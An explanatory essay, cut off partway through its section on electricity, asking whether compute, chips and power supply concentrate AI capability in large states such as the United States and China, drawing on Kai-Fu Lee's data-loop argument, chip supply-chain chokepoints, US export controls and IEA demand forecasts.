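# Do computing power, energy and industry concentrate AI power in large states?

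## The claim, and Kai-Fu Lee's argument from data

A country's population has long limited its power, because people staff its factories and fill its armies. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that limit. If software can do work that people did, a country can enlarge its workforce by buying machines. Analysts disagree about which countries this helps. Some expect small states with plenty of capital, such as Singapore, Norway or the United Arab Emirates, to gain most, because they lack people. Others expect AI to strengthen the largest states, above all the United States and China, because AI needs chips, electricity and factories in quantities that few countries can supply.

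Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made an early case for small states. In a July 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, they predicted that population would matter less for national power, as they thought it had after the first industrial revolution, and that small countries with a significant edge in AI would "punch far above their weight". The precedent only partly supports them. Industrial Britain was more powerful than countries with many times its population, but once its methods had spread, the more populous United States and Germany overtook it in steel. In *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the research institute Perry World House argued that the choices prosperous countries with small or medium populations, such as Singapore and South Korea, made about AI would affect their standing in the world. AI companies now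 address the question too. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) include the resources behind national power among the things that AI will change.

### Workers plus machines

A short sum shows how the small-state case works. Let L stand for a country's workers and C for the compute it can use, meaning the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Let b stand for the number of workers whose output one unit of compute can match. The country's effective workforce is then roughly

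L + b·C

This example uses two imaginary countries, one with 3 million workers and one with 150 million, and sets b at 2. Every number in the table is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Compute in each country | Small state's effective workforce | Large state's effective workforce | Large state's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 150 million | 50 to 1 |
| 10 million units each | 23 million | 170 million | 7 to 1 |
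| 100 million units each | 203 million | 350 million | 1.7 to 1 |
| Small 0.2 million, large 10 million | 3.4 million | 170 million | 50 to 1 |
| Small 0.2 million, large 100 million | 3.4 million | 350 million | 103 to 1 |

With equal compute, the small state nearly closes a gap of fifty to one. If compute is proportional to population, the gap stays the same, and if the large state gets 500 times as much compute, its lead doubles. As b·C grows, L matters less, and the ratio between the two workforces approaches the ratio between their stocks of compute. So the claim that AI separates power from population depends on who can obtain compute. A small rich state gains if money alone can buy it, but loses if getting chips also requires something that comes with size.

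The sum treats AI work as a perfect substitute for human work, which is generous because b may be high for drafting contracts and close to zero for laying bricks. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware to deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and started from the difference between L and C. Chipmakers and AI companies have shown that they can double the number of AI chips in a year, which nobody can do with a population.

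Newer figures are larger. In October 2026 Jason Li, in a report that appears under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million AI agents at once, using frontier models, the most capable of their time. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so if each one did as much per hour as a person, together they would do the work of some 140 to 720 million full-time workers. One per cent of the world's capacity would then equal 1.4 to 7 million workers. That would expand Norway's workforce of about 3 million by roughly half at the low end and more than triple it at the high end, while adding at most about 4 per cent to the US workforce of roughly 170 million.

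The value of b is also rising fast. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also at Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Everyone who owns chips and can get the newest models benefits from that fall. It makes compute matter more relative to people, but it does not determine who holds the compute.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. In training, developers start with random parameters, feed in text and adjust the numbers slightly wherever the predictions are off. They repeat this across much of what people have put online. The investor Kai-Fu Lee put it more simply in China Daily (2025), writing that developers "make AI read every book in the world". This takes the internet's text and a great many graphics processors,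 chips that do huge numbers of simple sums side by side.

A developer pays for training once per model, but running the model takes compute for every answer, so twice as much AI work needs about twice as many chips. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Some developers publish the parameters of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models, so a country can use one without paying to train it.

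### Lee's data loop

The best-known argument that AI favours large states was based on users and had little to do with chips. Kai-Fu Lee made it in a *New York Times* essay of June 2017, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, and then at length in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee, a computer scientist born in Taiwan, ran Google's business in China until 2009 and then founded Sinovation Ventures, which invests almost wholly in Chinese companies, so he had a financial interest in the outcome.

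One of Lee's favourite examples is a company that lends to a million people and records who repays. Software that trains on those records gets better at spotting bad risks, so fewer of the next loans default. With fewer losses, the company can offer better terms, which bring in more borrowers and therefore more records. Its success also attracts good engineers, who improve the software further. A rival that starts later has fewer records and a worse product, and it falls further behind each time the cycle repeats. Lee wrote that in AI "strength begets strength", and that the United States and China already had the talent, market share and data to start this cycle.

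Lee argued that data counted for more than brilliant researchers because deep learning, the method behind the AI of the time, already existed and now had to be applied. In a 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he described it as a tool for one narrow domain that needs a huge amount of data from that domain. By his rough count, the United States had ten times as many of the top thousand or so experts as China, but China had more of the next hundred thousand and far more of the next million. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summed up the book's thesis as a move from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with a lot of data beat geniuses. Chandler wrote that, on this view, China would overtake the United States within a decade.

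Lee described three dimensions of data to Gardels in *The Great AI Duopoly*, another 2018 interview. Breadth is the number of users. Quality is how well a company has structured and labelled its data, and Lee gave the United States a distinct advantage in this. Depth is how much the company records about each user. He thought China was well ahead in depth because people there paid bills, took out loans and bought groceries through their phones. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American one would have three to four times as many users and three to four times as much data on each, or about ten times as much data in all.

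His two accounts are inconsistent. He told Gardels that the two countries were roughly even on breadth, because the best American companies reach more than a billion users around the globe. Without breadth, the tenfold advantage shrinks to three- or fourfold, before any deduction for China's poorer labelling. Extra data also helps less and less. In the textbook case, statistical error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so ten times the data cuts the error to about a third, and four times the data cuts it to a half. Such a lead is useful, but a competitor with better engineers might well make it up.

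The concession about breadth matters more for the general question than for the contest with China, because a company that can gain users abroad does not need a large population at home. Lee made a similar exception for talent. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, other things being equal, a country's research ability should be roughly proportional to its population, because population determines how many geniuses it has, but that the United States escapes this rule by attracting students from everywhere. A small state could also try to recruit users and students from abroad. A defender of Lee would probably answer that American companies grew up in a big, rich home market before they expanded abroad. That is a fair point, but it depends on the number of customers with money, which population measures poorly.

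### Population as asset and as burden

In the 2017 essay, Lee predicted that most of the profit from AI would go to the United States and China, which could tax it to support the people whose jobs AI had taken. Other governments would have displaced workers but no such companies to tax. Unless they let their people fall into poverty, they would have to bargain with whichever of the two countries supplied most of their software. Each would become that country's "economic dependent", taking welfare subsidies in return for letting the supplier's companies keep profiting from local users.

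Lee described to Gardels an American zone of North America, Australia and Europe, and a Chinese one that would stretch across Southeast Asia and Africa and into part of South America. He agreed that Europe was more or less a technological colony of the Americans. In Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*, the worst-placed countries are those with large populations and no AI companies, whose people would be "data points" for foreign software.

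Lee treats China's billion people as an asset because they generate data, but he treats the developing world's large and growing population as a liability because he expects it to consist mostly of displaced workers. Both can be true, depending on who owns the companies. A billion users help a country whose own companies collect the data and pay tax on the profit, but the same population is a financial cost to a country without such companies.

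In terms of L + b·C, Lee expected L to lose much of its value, as Allen and Chan did. But he thought population would still matter, because people would supply the data that improves AI and so raises b.

Small rich states hardly appear in this argument. Lee's unlucky countries are populous and poor, and his reasoning does not carry over to Norway or the Emirates, which have few workers to compensate. A government can also share in an AI company's profits without taxing it at home by buying its shares, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund has done with the big American technology companies. Lee still holds his view about poor countries. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40% of jobs* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that he told a conference in December 2026 that taxing AI wealth could work for most countries but that poor ones "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax". At the same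 event he said that a company could add 10,000 AI workers to its staff. This is what b·C describes, and it does not depend on how many people live in the company's home country.

### Language models and the missing breakthrough

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that his case assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. He said this assumption might well be wrong, and that the United States would probably lead if a breakthrough came. In January 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* (2019), he was saying that China had taken the lead. The breakthrough came with large language models, which reached the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

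Language models broke the loop at its first step. Their developers trained them mostly on text from the public internet, which any company could gather, so a record of what a billion customers bought on their phones gave no great advantage. In a 2026 interview, Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee said that China's population had given it a data advantage in "AI 1.0", and that the advantage shifted with language models because the English-language text online was of particularly high quality. He expects China's advantage to return as companies gather more sound, video and data from the physical world. Once most developers could get similar text, much depended on how large a model they could afford to train, and so on compute. Brent Crane reported in a 2025 profile for The Wire China that 01.AI, the language-model company Lee founded in Beijing in 2023, was having to make do without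 the leading chips, which Lee called "not fun".

Crane's profile also shows how far off the forecast was by then. The research company Glass.AI found that China's AI sector was about the size of Britain's, though China has some twenty times as many people. In fairness to Lee, he had said in 2018 that Chinese technology was still substantially behind and that China's lead lay in turning AI into products. He said Chinese companies were then the most valuable in the world in speech recognition, machine translation and face recognition. The loop described these narrow applications well, but the field then moved to general models, where the early lead gave China little advantage.

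The forecast was partly right, since two countries lead and the rest trail far behind. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported that Stanford researchers had found Chinese models almost level with American ones in performance. They also found that the flow of technical experts into the United States, on which Lee based his exception for talent, was slowing to a trickle. In Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks called the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile".

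The forecast that the United States and China would lead in AI came true, but that is weak support for the theory that a large population of users produces AI power. India has more people than China, with hundreds of millions of them online, and it has not joined the two leaders. The United States and China also have deep capital markets and many experienced engineers, and two cases are too few to show from the outcome alone whether size or one of these other factors put them ahead.

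Lee has also softened his forecast of dependence. He told Capgemini that training a frontier model from scratch is beyond most countries, although Japan, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India have all said they want to build their own models. He advises almost everyone outside the United States and China to take a good open-weight model and train it further for the local language, values and law. He estimated that this would cost a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million for training from scratch. A country that does this still relies on foreigners for its next model, but it can keep running its current one whatever they decide, which makes it much less dependent than Lee forecast in 2017.

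Lee describes Chinese companies as the ones that have embraced open release, so the quality of such a model depends on the gap between them and American developers. His estimate of that gap has narrowed and then widened. In May 2024, he said in a Bloomberg interview, also carried by Fortune (2024), that no Chinese chatbot had yet given the country its own "ChatGPT moment" because none had been good enough. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model trained at low cost, he told Reuters that he had previously put China six to nine months behind in everything, but now thought it was three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, as The News International reported. In the 2026 Capgemini interview, he again put the gap at six to nine months. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by November 2026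 he put it at six to twelve months and called the United States "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

Lee sells AI in China, which is a reason to discount his optimism but makes his widened estimate more believable. He also told Capgemini that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and get models 90 to 95 per cent as capable. If that is about right, spending ten times as much as a competitor on training gives a lead of a year at most. A small rich state can then download a free model no more than about a year behind the best. How much work it gets out of that model depends on how many chips it can obtain to run it.

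## Chips: who makes them, who can buy them and who may

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. In a February 2026 lecture, the historian Chris Miller said that no country could produce even "a moderately advanced chip on its own" (reported in Regan, *Chips and Chokepoints*, 2026). Any state that wants compute, however large, therefore has to buy from foreigners at some stage, and it may be refused even if it has the money.

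### From design to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the design to a manufacturer, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses light to project the pattern onto discs of very pure silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that can print with it. TSMC repeats the process layer by layer and then cuts each disc into pieces called dies.

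These logic dies do the calculating, but they sit idle whenever data arrive too slowly. High-bandwidth memory, as Epoch AI describes it, addresses this by stacking memory dies and placing them right beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it. In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory on a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two logic dies to eight stacks of memory. Other companies build the packages into servers, and most of the servers go to data centres in the United States.

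Miller's *Chip War* (2022) argues that military and economic power depend on computing power, which in turn depends on chokepoints in this chain, steps controlled by so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can cut others off. His figures are for 2022 and are now out of date. Taiwanese chips then supplied 37 per cent of the computing power the world added each year, two South Korean companies made 44 per cent of all memory chips, and ASML made every extreme ultraviolet machine. In an interview about the book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, he put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at 90 per cent.

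The supply chain is still almost as concentrated as it was then. The table gives shares for 2025 from *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms. The figure for rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers need, comes from Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

| Step | Leading place | Share | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
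| Design of graphics processors | United States (Nvidia) | about 92% | 340 million |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | 18 million |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | about 90% | 23 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | most | 52 million |
| Rare earths for chipmaking | China | about 90% | 1.4 billion |

Two of the tightest bottlenecks in chip production are in places with around 20 million people. Miller attributes TSMC's rise to manufacturing only what others design. This let it take orders from chip designers everywhere and, by specializing, become better at manufacturing than anyone else. A company that sells to the whole world doesn't need a big domestic market, so TSMC's small home country did not hold it back.

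That is some comfort to small states in general but little to rich ones without such a company, because TSMC and ASML took decades to get where they are. Miller told the Council on Foreign Relations that China had spent many tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry, with some real successes in design and "many abject failures and some outright frauds". If China couldn't reach the front of chipmaking with that much money and that many engineers, Norway or the Emirates probably can't either, and will have to buy their chips from foreign companies.

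### Who can use a chokepoint

A government has less control over a chokepoint than the local company's market share suggests if that company relies on American parts or machines. TSMC's factories use American machines, and ASML gets the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. US law also covers foreign goods made with American technology. US export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods abroad, can therefore apply to a Taiwanese factory selling to a Chinese customer. In 2020, according to Miller's book, the US government used this power to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and none has gone there.

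South Korea is in a similar position. SK Hynix, one of the two companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory, has to ask permission to equip its own factories in China. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) reports that the company was negotiating licences for the equipment in October 2026.

The United States also depends on other countries. Regan reported, citing Miller's data, that it relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical parts of the supply chain. In theory, the Dutch government could refuse machines to an American factory. But ASML would then risk losing American parts and some of its best customers, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence, as Taiwan does much more acutely. The small states that control chokepoints have used them against China in step with the US government, but none has used one against the United States. Their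 position gives them some bargaining power and gives others a good reason to protect them, but it hardly lets them act as they please.

China acted alone in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within weeks, it and the United States agreed a truce in which each suspended some of its restrictions. Rare earths are a less sophisticated product than lithography machines, and according to Ruberry only a little over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originates in China. China could still act alone because it could withstand retaliation. Size is therefore a real advantage in using a chokepoint, though not in acquiring one.

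### Where the compute is

TSMC packages nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every chip crosses a border on its way to a buyer and appears in customs records. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI combined those records with data on China's own production and estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker.

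Customs records can miss smuggled chips, but they sometimes reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap that Epoch AI thinks is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute but only 3 per cent of the world's. The United States would still lead even if the highest estimate were correct.

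Population and economic size don't explain these shares. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and a quarter of its output, yet it has most of the compute. China has far more people and roughly a fifth of world output, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives all Chinese companies together just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. The US lead belongs to a few companies more than to the country as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centre holdings, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Epoch AI gives Google alone about a quarter of the world total.

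The customs estimate is based on the country where chips end up, whereas the hyperscalers' share is based on who owns them. The chips in a Google data centre in Finland, for example, are in Finland but belong to an American company. The 5 per cent for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and any compute those companies rent abroad, which is partly why it is lower than the 10 per cent for chips in China.

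Hosting a data centre gives a government different powers from being home to the company that owns it. The host country can tax the data centre, refuse it electricity or, in an emergency, seize it. The owner decides who gets to use the chips, and the owner's government can give the owner orders. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, made the same distinction across 137 elements of the AI supply chain. They linked companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they found four positions on its territory and one held by its companies. They warned that neither kind of connection by itself gives a government control. A small state that attracts a hyperscaler's data centre gets construction work, tax and perhaps a faster service, but it can't assume that its own people will be able to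 use the chips in a shortage.

### China's shortage

China has the population, the factories, the engineers and more spare electricity than the United States, but it has less computing power, so size alone is not enough.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also some seven times as powerful on paper. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent within Epoch AI's error margins. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100.

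Both gaps result from chokepoints. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet machines and fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects this to remain true until at least 2030. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Huawei's best chip last year contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, the share would rise to only 11 per cent.

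The comparison in H100-equivalents somewhat understates Huawei's chips, because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Epoch AI found that the better version of Huawei's 950 might equal Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. These strengths come nowhere near closing a gap of twenty-five to one, and Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably achieve less of their rated performance.

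Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres and illustrates the country's chip shortage. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs. From the units' size and type, they worked out how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips were there. They estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI sites, counting those under construction.

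Chinese companies can't currently get the chips they want. Their revenue may also limit how much they would buy if they were free to, since Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. A small state that the United States turns down therefore can't count on getting Chinese chips instead.

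China's size may even add to its exposure. Epoch AI used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China assembles many of the world's phones, cars and machines, and nearly all of them need chips.

Miller (2025) gave a similar assessment to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025. His testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cited median estimates that China's capacity to make advanced chips in 2026 and 2027 would be under 5 per cent of the West's. He attributed the American lead to a partnership with Taiwan and South Korea, and saw no sign of smuggling on a scale that affected the strategic balance. Epoch AI's later estimate supports his view of the balance between the two countries, but it also implies that smuggled chips provide a third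 of China's compute, a substantial share for China itself.

Size is still an advantage, and a large state that was allowed to buy chips could buy a great many. China makes a few per cent of what Nvidia makes, but no small state could produce a complete substitute for the foreign supply chain. China's shortage also results from US export controls, which could change. Miller suggested in his 2026 lecture that without them China might already lead the world in AI. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit up to a million chips, which is more compute than Huawei will make in all of 2026. Three million would give China more than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council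 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### What a sovereign fund could buy

A small rich state has the opposite problem, since it has the money but makes no chips. How much compute it could buy depends on the cost of data centres, whose size is usually measured by the power supplied to their computers. A gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Chinese site at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, including chips. That works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. A site with Nvidia chips might cost more per gigawatt, but it would also do much more computing.

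Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $2 trillion, so a one-gigawatt site would cost about 2 per cent of it. The same site would cost about a tenth of the holdings of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund with more than $300 billion. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. If all of it had gone into sites like Horinger, it would have bought between 10 and 11 gigawatts.

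So Norway could not outspend the hyperscalers for long, but it may not have to. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt holds about 476,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 12 Norwegians. Liang's figures imply a world total of somewhere above 40 million. If 72 per cent of that is in the United States, Americans have about one for every 11 people. A single gigawatt would therefore bring Norway almost level with the United States per head, even with inferior chips. In the sum L + b·C, this is the case in which a small population gains most from machines. (Much of the compute in the United States serves customers abroad, so Americans' own share is smaller than this.)

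In absolute terms, the same gigawatt is about 1 per cent of the world's compute and less than half of Colossus 2. It would be plenty for running models on a national scale but rather little for competing to train the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country that bought once and stopped would lose more than half its share within a year. To keep up, Norway would have to add one and a half times its original purchase in the next year, and more again after that. Falling prices would offset part of the cost, and a fund of that size could afford it for some years.

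The sum leaves out physical risk. In its analysis of the 2026 war in Iran, Epoch AI concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction worldwide but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A small state with all its compute in one or two places has fewer alternatives if it loses a site than a continent-sized state does.

### Permission to buy

Abu Dhabi can afford a gigawatt of computing capacity, but it needs a US licence to buy the chips. Miller told the Senate that the Trump administration was allowing advanced chips to go to trading partners such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE under security controls, and that this made them less likely to build on Chinese chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Cottier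 and Bye count a chip of that generation as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each licence covered up to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Huawei, China's biggest chip designer, has running at Horinger, one of its largest sites. US permission thus allowed companies from two countries with small populations to buy computing power on this scale.

The US government can also narrow such permission. In November 2026 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed the rules because Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting access to them over the internet, in data centres outside China. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит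 санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that China would rent about a million H100-equivalents of compute abroad in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a data centre anywhere to have a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It adds requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there might be diverted.

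Singapore is rich, stable and on good terms with the United States, but it now needs American permission to buy chips for its own companies. An American company that builds a data centre in Singapore is exempt, provided the seller reports the sale. Brazil, with more than 210 million people, got the same terms as Singapore, with 6 million. Norway is not among the five countries. Under the rule, a buyer's treatment depends on where it is headquartered and how far the US government trusts that country to keep chips out of Chinese hands, not on the country's population or wealth.

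## Electricity: how much AI needs and who can supply it in time

A country that has obtained chips also needs electricity to run them. Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and energy is the total it draws over time. Developers size data centres by power because the cables and generators that serve them must be able to meet peak demand. National statistics usually give energy, in terawatt-hours a year.

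The UAE has announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, which is among the planned sites in *Compute Forecast*, an estimate of growth in AI computing capacity by the scenario project Europe 2031. One gigawatt used continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, amounts to 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load.

| Country | Electricity in a year (terawatt-hours) | The campus as a share |
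|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 57 | 77% |
| Norway | about 140 | 31% |
| UAE | about 160 | 27% |
| United States | 4,300 | 1% |
| China | 9,500 | 0.5% |

The American and Chinese totals are for generation in 2023 and come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The other three are rounded figures for about the same time.

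The United States or China could power such a campus without much trouble, but the UAE would need over a quarter more electricity than it uses now. Its four nuclear reactors at Barakah took about twelve years to build and produce around 40 terawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the campus would use at full load. Norway would have less difficulty powering the one-gigawatt site that its sovereign fund could easily afford. The site would add about 6 per cent to national demand, and Norway usually exports more electricity than it imports.

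Full load is an upper limit, because servers are not always busy. Data centres worldwide draw on average about 48 per cent of their installed capacity, and at that rate the campus would use 21 terawatt-hours a year. But the grid would still have to be able to deliver close to five gigawatts whenever the servers needed it.

### The International Energy Agency's forecast

The standard forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its 32 member governments. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The United States accounted for 45 per cent of that, China for 25 and Europe for 15. The agency expected data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

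Its method starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, both in the past and in the industry's own projections. For each type of server, the agency estimates the average power draw as

idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

where utilisation is the share of the server's capacity in use. It adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies by a ratio that accounts for cooling and other overheads. In 2025 the computing equipment used 352 terawatt-hours and the ratio was 1.38, which gives about 485 terawatt-hours in all.

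Counting shipments ties the forecast to what factories can make. Developers' announcements are a much worse guide. In Texas, data centres and other large users had requested more than 230 gigawatts of grid connections by January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts.

The update of April 2026, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, gives these figures, in terawatt-hours:

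| Region | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 224 | 426 | 46% | 45% |
| China | 102 | 117 | 277 | 24% | 29% |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 114 | 15% | 12% |
| Middle East | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| World | 416 | 485 | 945 | 100% | 100% |

Data centres worldwide used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 per cent more. The agency still hardly changed its projection for 2030 of about 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Investment had boomed, but shortages of memory chips, grid connections and electrical equipment had also worsened. The agency's alternative cases for 2030 range from 833 to 1,008 terawatt-hours. For 2035 the range is much wider, from 942 to 1,637.

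Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data centres alone will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. At the 48 per cent average load, they would use nearly 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, well over the IEA's 2030 figure for all data centres.

The IEA's forecast is also a poor guide to small states. The agency expects the whole Middle East to use 3 terawatt-hours in 2030. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the first 1.4 gigawatts of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the Emirati campus, will be complete by January 2028. Even at the region's average load of 45 per cent, that phase would use 5.5 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA divides its world total among regions mainly using a supplier's market data, which can easily miss one very large project in a small market. It acknowledges that cancelling or delaying a single site could fundamentally change the outlook for some regions.

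The IEA forecasts energy demand and does not model national power. Other analysts conclude from its figures that large states will dominate AI, and the agency's own statements come somewhat close to that view. Its 2025 report says that countries able to deliver energy "at speed and scale" will be best placed to benefit. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the press release for the update, IEA director Fatih Birol said that countries with secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity would be "one step ahead". Neither statement says that a country must be large, though size helps a country deliver energy at scale.

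### Total generation, spare capacity and speed

In his Senate testimony, Miller also named computing power, brain power and electrical power as the inputs to AI leadership, and said that the United States had a "severe disadvantage" in electrical power. He said that China was adding coal, nuclear and solar capacity faster than any other major country, while slow permits, a shortage of transmission lines and local resistance held back American projects. The United States, he said, was already unable to make full use of its lead in chips.

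An advantage in electricity can mean generating a lot of it, having spare capacity, or being able to connect new customers quickly. Miller's testimony covers all three, but they have different consequences for small states.

China generates far more electricity than the United States. It produced a third as much in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026, against close to 2 per cent in the United States. Growth of 5.5 per cent on China's 2023 total would be more than 500 terawatt-hours, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

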